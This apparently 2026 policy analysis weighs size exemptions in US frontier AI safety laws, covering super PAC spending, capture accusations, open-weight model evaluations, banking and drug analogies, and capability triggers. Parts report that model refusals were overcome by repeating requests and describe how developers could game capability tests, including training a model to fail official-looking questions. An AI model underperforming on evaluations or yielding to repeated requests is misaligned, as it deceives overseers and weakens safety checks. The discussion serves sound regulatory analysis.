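*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports the donations to Leading the Future, citing federal filings. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported Anthropic's donation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donation on elections.

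Four people supplied about $75 million of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's committees raised, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of AI money in politics. About a third of that $75 million came from the household of OpenAI's president. In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, may account for some of the difference.

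The committees spent $37.6 million across 50 races, including $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Essentially all of the remaining $8.2 million went to opposing Bores, a New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act. His House primary drew more than $40 million of outside money, making it the most expensive of the cycle. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation. Leading the Future didn't celebrate publicly, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and one critic took this as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat.

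The network spent more cautiously after that. The most it spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, and some of that money came from a new committee set up to support data centres. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, and that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million for the next Congress, which may take up the FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules again.

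### The accusation of regulatory capture

Opponents of frontier laws often say that Anthropic supports them to hold back smaller rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were harming startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that the dispute seems to have started with Anthropic's support for SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly before it passed. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack perplexing and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry.

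The exemptions are the main evidence against Sacks's charge, since a company trying to crush startups would want the law to cover them. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it approved of exempting smaller companies because they were less likely to develop powerful models. Its own federal proposal, whose low compute threshold Sacks criticised, also exempts developers with little revenue and spending.

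The accusation is stronger if it is about disadvantaging Anthropic's large rivals. SB 53 largely formalised Anthropic's existing practices, so it burdens Anthropic less than a less careful competitor. Anthropic also wrote that without the law, laboratories might cut back their safety work to compete. Among established companies, the most exposed would be one such as Meta or xAI, neither of which is Little Tech. Anthropic could therefore have a commercial interest in the law even though it exempts startups. Whether the law reduces risk is a separate question from why Anthropic supports it.

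Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". Amodei also said that the cost of computing concentrates power in AI with or without regulation. Sacks answered that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, like the queues at American driving licence offices. That is a fair objection to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require an evaluation before release, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't make any company wait for permission.

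Kahn, an editor at Fortune, compared AI with restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison supports some regulation, but it is little help in judging how much a frontier startup could bear, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

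The investors behind the campaign have their own financial interests. In 2024, a16z said its funds held stakes in nearly 100 companies developing AI. *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* notes that its portfolio includes OpenAI. OpenAI is far above every size threshold, so an exemption for small firms doesn't help it, but a federal law that displaced state rules without imposing comparable duties would help it a great deal. This may be one reason the campaign continued after the exemptions, although a firm that sincerely believed in regulating only misuse would have done the same.

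### How much startups have at stake

Most startups will never have duties under a frontier law. Appenzeller said that the average company in a16z's portfolio that develops its own model builds on someone else's. He also said a few doctoral students can sometimes raise over $100 million, enough to train a model that some people would call frontier. A similar team with somewhat more money could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and would then be subject to the lighter duties in all three states.

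Startups have a larger indirect stake, because they depend on models that other companies train. a16z warned in 2024 that if California's attorney general had a covered model shut down under SB 1047, every startup using it might lose access. Appenzeller said that fear of lawsuits had already made American companies more reluctant to publish open models, and that some of the best now come from China as a result. If a law discouraged Meta from publishing its weights, a 10-person company that fine-tunes them would suffer even though it was exempt. This indirect harm is the campaign's best argument, and size thresholds don't prevent it. The argument applies much less to SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement, than to SB 1047 or to the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act bill.

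Conflicting state laws are a real risk, but so far mostly for other kinds of AI regulation. Perault and Ramaswamy count more than 100 state AI laws enacted in 2024 and more than 1,000 proposals in 2025. None of the 2024 laws was a frontier safety law, as California's, the first, came later. If ten more states copied California's text, a small frontier developer could send them all the same short report and follow the earliest deadline for reporting incidents. Its costs would be much higher if each state added its own requirements, as Illinois did with audits for large developers. A federal law could prevent that without ending all duties on developers, so the risk of conflicting laws is a stronger reason for a single rule than for a weak one.

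It is hard to know how many founders agree with the campaign, because nobody appears to have published a representative survey of their views on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Y Combinator letter shows that many founders were willing to oppose SB 1047, but their investor wrote it, and it included the false claim about jail. Founders who believed that claim might have been less worried by the August version, which had no criminal penalties.

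## The case against exempting small developers with powerful models

The investors behind the Little Tech campaign complain that frontier AI laws could bind too many startups. Other critics complain that the same laws bind too few. Their argument has three steps:

1. The harm a model can do depends on its abilities and safeguards, whatever its developer earns.
2. A small company can train a model with dangerous abilities, or distil one from a larger company's model.
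3. If the law exempts the small company, the public faces a danger that the law would have covered had a larger company built the same model.

### Newsom, the legislature and the CCIA

The best-known version of the argument is in Newsom's (2024) message vetoing SB 1047. He wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate models by their cost and computing or by each system's actual risks. He argued that a bill covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous".

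Newsom's message gives less support for regulating startups than its critics and admirers often assume, because he was writing about small models rather than small companies. Google can make a small model, and a startup with $140 million to spend on chips can train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Removing the revenue tests from the state laws wouldn't extend those laws to specialised models, since they apply only to general-purpose foundation models. The revoked Executive Order 14110 came closer to addressing Newsom's concern because it set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

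*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts Newsom appointed after the veto, called thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to make it possible to replace the measure itself as well as the number. Its examples of frontier models in March 2025 also show that a capable model can be small. They included xAI's Grok-3 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Training a dense model of that size on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure) would take about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, or $5.4 million of rented computing at the prices used earlier. Grok-3 took about 120 times as many operations. The $5.4 million leaves out research and failed experiments, and Alibaba is a very large company, but a startup could afford a final run of that size.

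According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to promptly send the legislature a proposal on finding that developers who were poorly funded or well behind the frontier might create substantial catastrophic risk. The attorney general could not have extended the law to those developers without a new act.

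The most direct objection to regulating by company size comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for larger technology companies. In CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), two of its policy managers object that both states' bills focus on large developers, when small ones can build "potentially risky models with similar capabilities". They add that downstream companies can modify a model and make it less safe.

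CCIA has an interest in this argument because the full duties fall on companies like its members, while the exemptions help smaller competitors. It joined a coalition letter against the California bill and asked for a veto of New York's. The article doesn't propose extending any duty to small developers, and it argues against mandatory audits. CCIA uses the gap as a reason to oppose the laws, but it could also be a reason to extend them to small developers. CCIA's factual claim about small developers may still be right, and evaluators have since tested it.

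### How far smaller laboratories trail

The best evidence comes from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, because they publish their weights and anyone can test their models. Evaluators usually express a model's position as a delay, the time between its release and that of the earliest leading model that did equally well.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale. CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. Under that assumption, GPT-5.5 would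 succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested a delay of only two months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were unpublished, so developers couldn't have trained on them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others to an expert, and simulated company networks that a model has to attack by itself. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has fewer of those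 tests. In 2025 it had mostly found open-weight models to be six to ten months behind the frontier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also estimates a delay of four months for hacking, and about six months for abilities overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the Epoch AI figure for Z.ai's next model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the shortest delay, using an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis.

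| Model | What the evaluator measured | Delay behind leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | Hacking (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability, at release (Raschka) | 64 days |

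The delays are longer for the most dangerous hacking skills. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 separate tasks built around real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

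These simulated networks have no one defending them, so completing the attack shows little more than that a model could break into a small, badly protected company. The index Raschka used measures general ability, which may be a poor guide to skill in hacking or biology. All the comparisons also use models available to the public. Leading laboratories may have had better ones in private for months, which would make the true delays longer.

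More companies are also reaching this level. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were working at the open-weight frontier. Richer companies do not necessarily do better. Amazon released the leading American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, and Raschka found that it was 175 days behind, nearly three times as far as Moonshot's model had been.

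These evaluations show that companies with modest sales can build models roughly as capable as the leading ones of a few months earlier. None of the evaluations reports how much computing power training took, so some of the models may fall below the American laws' compute threshold and be exempt regardless of their developers' revenue.

### What smaller laboratories publish and what their models refuse

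A capable model from a careful startup might need no special attention. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of how careful the companies are. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities, policies for whistleblowers and plans for keeping control of advanced systems. Seven experts graded each company from F to A+, and the institute converted the grades to numbers from 0 to 4.3 and averaged them. The table also includes scores from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

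| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
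| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The three smaller laboratories, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, all failed on risk assessment, and the panel found that none had published a full safety framework. The panel gave Z.ai credit for being more open than other Chinese companies, but thought the company's rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation. It also criticised Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI.

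Size explains only part of the pattern. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai but scored almost exactly the same, and xAI, which has trained some of the largest models, scored lower than both. Exempting small companies would leave out some of the developers with the worst records, but a size test would also be a poor way to identify them.

The scores partly measure what companies choose to publish. A laboratory that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing about it would score badly. Answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators, and Z.ai returned it while DeepSeek and Mistral didn't. Another is signing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is closer to a political position than a safety practice. The July edition also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of DeepSeek's fall. One of the seven graders leads Encode, which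 sponsored SB 53.

Mistral's score seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that removing exemptions makes small companies careful. The EU's model rules have no exemption for size, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

Direct tests of a model don't depend on what its developer publishes. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds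 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that a separate comparison of how safely models behave as autonomous agents also ranked open-weight models worst.

### Three defences of the exemptions

Supporters of exemptions reply that small laboratories usually trail large ones. If so, a company already subject to full duties will meet each new danger first, describe it in its risk assessments and report any incident, so governments will know what to expect before a startup reaches the same point. AISI likewise describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare. The evidence above supports the premise, since every smaller laboratory that evaluators tested was behind.

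But a revenue test doesn't measure whether a company is behind. Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI, and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, more than 600 times that revenue. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, and Z.ai had trained a model above 10^26 operations, California's law would treat it as a large frontier developer only from 1 January 2029, after it made $840 million in 2028. Until then it could keep releasing models a few months behind the best ones without writing a framework.

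The defence is weakest for laboratories with billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence. Evaluators use a company's released models to estimate how far behind it is, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay of a laboratory that releases nothing. It might be two years behind or slightly ahead. A company with small sales can lead, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4 in 2022, before it had a large business selling models. If a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence were the first to meet a new danger, no larger company would have reported it beforehand.

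Anthropic made a different argument when it endorsed SB 53, that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. This is true of startups in general, but the revenue test matters only for the few that pass the compute threshold. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on research is very likely trying to build a powerful model. Anthropic also warned that the compute threshold might miss some powerful models, and asked that regulators be able to update the rules.

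The remaining defence of the exemption is that a rule which drives out newcomers also does harm, including to safety. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a few companies dominate the market for frontier models, so a flaw in one model could disrupt hospitals and banks at the same time. New competitors would reduce that dependence. But compliance costs of the size assumed earlier would threaten only laboratories with small budgets, and no investor would close a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year to avoid them. This defence therefore supports exempting companies with little money to spend, as entity-based regulation would, but gives no reason to exempt well-funded companies that have no customers.

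A harder objection to answer is that the small developers with the best-documented powerful models are in China, where an American state would struggle to collect a fine. If California imposed full duties on every startup that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would bind American newcomers while models with similar abilities kept arriving from abroad. The extra safety would come mainly from regulating American laboratories that are ahead of the Chinese ones or keep their models private.

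### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights changes how a small developer compares with a larger company. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, add filters or withdraw the model. AISI points out that after publication, people can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on private computers where nobody is monitoring it. CAISI adds that this is true however well the safeguards resist clever prompts. If Amazon found that Ergo could help make a weapon, it could not recall every copy, and neither could a startup in the same position.

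Once copies exist, using them can also be cheap. One long attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, although each wouldn't get as far.

Publishing weights also has benefits, some of which go to startups. AISI notes that a company can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Outside researchers also need access to weights for some safety work. A rule that discouraged all open releases would lose these benefits to prevent a few dangerous releases.

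Newsom's veto message suggested paying more attention to how people use AI, such as whether a system makes critical decisions. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that restricting the use of an unsafe model after someone has built it can't work, because no one can enforce the restrictions on users or on the system itself. This is close to correct for a model that anyone can download, but too strong for one on a company's own servers, where the company can cut off a customer.

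Only duties that apply before publication can prevent a dangerous open release. A small frontier developer in California has no duty to test its model before releasing it, and its incident reports would come after copies had spread. The exemption therefore removes the checks that matter most for open models. Companies that publish these models may also stay exempt the longest, because giving a model away brings in little revenue.

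The MONITOR Act, a new bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A size exemption would matter more in a licensing system like this than in a reporting law, because an exempt company could release a model that officials would have refused to approve. Neither this bill nor the revised FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws, a change from the FRONTIER Act's July text. States could still impose duties on small developers that Congress had left out.

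### What a few months' delay is worth

Few people on either side deny that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever built it, and the tests leave little doubt that companies with modest sales can build capable models. The two sides disagree about whether a capability does less harm when a small company reaches it some months after a large one. The argument for the exemptions depends on that delay making the public safer, while opponents think the danger is much the same.

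The strength of this case depends on the kind of danger. The skills that help hackers also help the people who repair software. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If software companies learn of such flaws and fix them within four months, a startup's model that reaches the same level later will find fewer to exploit. However, AISI doubts that there is much time to spare, and many organisations take longer than four months to update their systems.

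The delay helps much less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine, stockpiling treatments and training hospitals can take years. A model that arrives six months after the first dangerous one would face almost the same defences. GLM-5.2's weaker refusals on biology therefore matter more to the argument over exemptions than its hacking scores, even though CAISI measured only how readily the model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

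## Lighter duties for small firms instead of exemption

Lawmakers have several options between full duties and almost none, which the argument over a few months' delay leaves out. Most of these options make compliance cheaper for a small developer by shifting the cost to someone else or postponing it.

| Option | Who pays | What officials learn about the model | For AI, who has tried or proposed it |
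|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer duties in a lower tier | The developer, a little | Almost nothing about its dangers | California, New York and Illinois; the EU's Code of Practice accepts shorter reports from small firms |
| Grace period | The developer, later | Nothing until the period ends | Illinois, for audits; the FRONTIER Act bill, for companies entering its large tier |
| Free government testing | Taxpayers | What it can do on tests the developer didn't choose | UK and US institutes, for some models; China, before public launch |
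| Shared evaluators | All developers, through a common fund | An outsider's view of its risks | Anthropic |
| Standard forms | The developer, a few hours' work | Whatever the form asks | Bommasani and colleagues |
| Fees by size | Mostly large developers | Nothing directly | Illinois, which charges only large developers |
| Capability trigger | Whoever runs the tests | How well it does dangerous tasks | Large laboratories, in their own safety policies |

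Standard forms are the least burdensome change. A small frontier developer in California already publishes seven basic facts about each new model. The state could also ask whether anyone tested the model for help with weapons or hacking, and what they found. Answering would take little time for a laboratory that had run the tests, and the answers would show which laboratories hadn't. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already have much of the information that transparency rules require, and that governments can cut costs further with a good reporting system and fewer duplicate requests.

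One proposal would let a developer skip some incident reporting if it tests a model thoroughly before release and publishes a summary. This looks like a bad trade for the public. Incident reports cost a company nothing unless something goes wrong, and tests before release can't reveal everything that happens afterwards. Excusing a well-tested model from an audit instead would save a small developer more money and lose less information.

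A national government could afford to test models for free. The Future Society's highest estimate for an outside evaluation was €410,000 per model. At that price, testing all 30 models that Epoch AI projected would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 would cost about €12 million. Finding staff would be harder, since the EU's whole evaluation unit had 36 people when it began enforcement. Officials can test open models without permission, but they would need a legal right of access to a startup's private models. Anthropic suggests that a government agency could eventually replace private evaluators.

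Until then, its framework would pay evaluators from government money or a common industry fund, so that none depends on a single developer. Officials would rate the evaluators and could assign the best ones to developers at random, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Suppose the fund needed $20 million a year and developers with $200 billion in combined revenue contributed in proportion to their sales. A laboratory with $40 million in sales would pay $4,000, and one with no sales would pay nothing, however much it had raised from investors. Research spending might therefore be a fairer basis.

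### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion threshold

The United States has already eased rules for mid-sized banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet stricter standards for capital, access to cash and risk management. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed did so, but its standards for these banks were milder than those for the largest banks.

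Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology startups, had about $50 billion in assets at the end of 2017 and had begun discussing its move to the stricter regime. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) found that the new law interrupted this process. The bank kept four or five examiners, who used methods designed for banks below $50 billion, and its managers made no plan to meet the higher standards. Because the rule used a four-quarter average of assets, the bank did not enter the upper tier until mid-2021, although it had ended 2020 with $113 billion. By December 2021 it had $209 billion.

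Changing tiers caused further delay. In late 2021 the new examiners proposed lowering one of the bank's ratings, but officials put off the decision for six months, partly because the previous team had rated the bank well only a few months earlier. The Fed was still adding key members to the new supervisory team in August 2022. In March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California closed the bank the day after that.

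Official reviews disagree about how far the easing was to blame. The first, by the Federal Reserve (2023), was led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. It named four causes, putting the bank's own managers first, and included the easing because it had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. But the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* says tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The inspector general criticized the examiners more heavily. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general's report blames the easing for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

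In September 2026 Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, announced early findings from a new review by an outside firm, Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Bowman denied the easing had caused the delays and blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing. The evidence for this is hard to judge because the Fed hasn't released the full report. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the early findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senators had questioned Starling's independence in a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They wrote that the firm appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules that carried out the easing, and that Bowman had voted for those rules.

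For AI, the timeline matters more than who was to blame. A fast-growing firm spent about three extra years under supervision designed for smaller firms, and its new supervisors knew little about it when it changed tiers. California's revenue test has a similar delay because it is based on the previous calendar year. A laboratory could enter California's large tier with nothing on file except transparency reports that don't cover danger.

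Size was also a poor guide to the harm SVB could do. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* quotes Barr's conclusion that the bank's failure threatened the wider system in ways the Fed's tiers didn't account for.

The comparison with Silicon Valley Bank makes the AI laws look better than they are in some respects. The bank had examiners throughout and had left 31 of their warnings unresolved, about three times the average for similar banks, whereas a small frontier developer has no examiner. A bank's assets also bear some relation to the damage its failure can do, but a laboratory's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. And the government could protect the bank's depositors after it failed, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have copied its weights.

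### Medicines

American drug law waives a fee for some small companies but holds them to the same standard of proof as large ones. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a new drug works, whatever the applicant's size, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learns as much about a small company's drug as about a large one's. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review an application that includes clinical data. A company with fewer than 500 employees, counting its affiliates, can have the fee waived for its first application if it has no approved drug on the market.

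Copying only the fee waiver would do little for an AI startup. None of the American state laws charges small developers a fee, so relief should target the cost of testing. A drug company usually pays for its own trials, and investors fund them because approval gives the company something valuable to sell. A safety test gives an AI laboratory no comparable reward, which is a reason for the government to pay for it.

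Drug regulators also have a narrower question to answer. A company asks for approval to treat a particular condition in particular patients, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Researchers have also spent decades agreeing on how to run drug trials. Patients accept a drug's side effects in return for its benefits, but the victims of a biological attack might never have used the model that was used to help plan it.

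### Pathogens

The US rules on dangerous pathogens and toxins depend on what a laboratory holds. Under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without registering, unless an exemption applies. The Code of Federal Regulations (2007) defines an "entity" to include government agencies, universities, companies and sole proprietorships, so a scientist working alone needs the same registration as a large drug company.

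The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system, had 230 registered entities in 2024. About 36 percent were academic, 17 percent commercial and 5 percent private. So a rule without a size exemption can apply to few organisations if its trigger is narrow. The count doesn't measure how many small laboratories gave up this research to avoid the rules, which is the effect that AI startups worry about.

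Officials can list pathogens in advance, and a laboratory that orders a listed microbe knows what it will receive. The Agriculture Department reviews its part of the list every two years, according to Justia's *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024). Legislators could also list dangerous AI abilities, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent, but a developer can't tell from a model's weights whether the model has one of them, and may not know until someone tests it.

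### Triggers based on capability

Under a capability trigger, a developer's duties begin when its model reaches a set result on specified tests. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already apply this idea through their own policies, which require stronger security and release controls when a model reaches certain abilities.

Testing the finished product could catch models that stay below a compute threshold because they rely on distillation, fine-tuning or heavy inference. It could also catch models built from parts of existing models and models made by expanding an existing one, which *Beyond Training* also lists. The tester would have to let each model work on a problem for as long as a customer could let it.

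Lawmakers would have to choose between a fixed standard and one that moves with the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind overall, would probably qualify, as would the newer models from Z.ai and Moonshot, regardless of their developers' revenue. The industry's Frontier Model Forum instead defines frontier models as those that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If progress stalled, few new models would meet that definition, even though they would be no safer. As with compute thresholds, a standard that moves with the frontier also stops covering old models that are still dangerous.

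Because these tests need a finished model, they can't trigger duties that apply during training. But Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can repeat a test, while checking compute may require access to the developer's computing resources. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones, and proposes using the tests to adjust compute thresholds over time. The FRONTIER Act bill would allow those thresholds only to be raised.

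### What a small laboratory would have to run

A capability trigger can't exempt a small laboratory from testing, because the test results determine whether it has further duties. The table gives an illustrative testing budget for a laboratory that has trained a model with 10^25 operations, assuming the government supplies the test questions and simulated networks.

| Work | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
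| 70 short hacking tasks | 10 tries each at $2 | $1,400 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | 30 attempts at $85 | $2,550 |
| Biology answers marked by specialists | 100 hours at $200 | $20,000 |
| Trial of whether novices plan better with the model's help | 40 people for 16 hours at $50 | $32,000 |
| Engineers to run everything, including tests for deception | 480 hours at $150 | $72,000 |
| Total | | About $128,000 |

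Only the $85 figure comes from a real evaluation, AISI's tests of Claude. The total is close to the Future Society's estimate of €138,000 for an outside evaluation of a model this size, and about 0.9 percent of the $14 million computing bill. Writing new tests would cost much more, so a law that left each startup to write its own would favour large companies.

The same tests would cost over 100 times as much as the final training run of DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter model. If 1,000 startups fine-tuned models that cheaply, testing them all would cost $128 million. A quick check with ordinary benchmarks might cost $500 per model. If only 20 models then needed the full tests, the total would fall to about $3 million. The check would miss a model that was weak overall but very good at biology, so it would also need some biology questions.

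### How a developer could game the trigger

Silicon Valley Bank failed its own tests of whether it could survive a cash shortage. The Federal Reserve found that the bank responded partly by changing its assumptions, so that the risk appeared smaller. An AI lab that ran its own tests could do something similar without reporting a false number.

A small firm testing its own model could make too few attempts to detect a dangerous capability. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten tries. If its true success rate is 10 percent, a firm that tried three times would have a 73 percent chance of seeing no success. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to 4 percent, and the extra 27 attempts cost about $2,300 at $85 each. Requiring a minimum number of attempts would therefore be cheap.

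A developer could stay below a test threshold by repeating the test and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose duties begin when a model solves at least half of 40 tasks. A model that solves 55 percent on average would fall short by chance about one time in five. If the developer ran five fresh sets of 40 tasks, it would have about a 70 percent chance of getting at least one score below the threshold. Requiring developers to report every run would prevent this only if officials could inspect the records.

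A laboratory could also give its model little time and no tools during the test, or leave on safeguards that users can bypass. It could test an early version and then add more reinforcement learning. It could train the model to fail questions that resemble the official ones, though this is harder if evaluators keep some tests unpublished, as CAISI does.

A developer that removed hazardous biology from its training data to stay below the threshold would be responding well to the law, because its model would be less dangerous. If the model is open, evaluators should also check whether a little fine-tuning restores the hazardous ability.

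The simplest way for a developer to avoid the duties is never to test its models. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and warn that such rules can fail because companies quietly treat themselves as exempt. Officials would therefore need to run some of the tests themselves and penalise false results. If they retested one model in five, and the duties triggered by passing the threshold cost $3 million a year, a fine would have to exceed $15 million to make a year of cheating unprofitable. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and it doesn't apply to small frontier developers.
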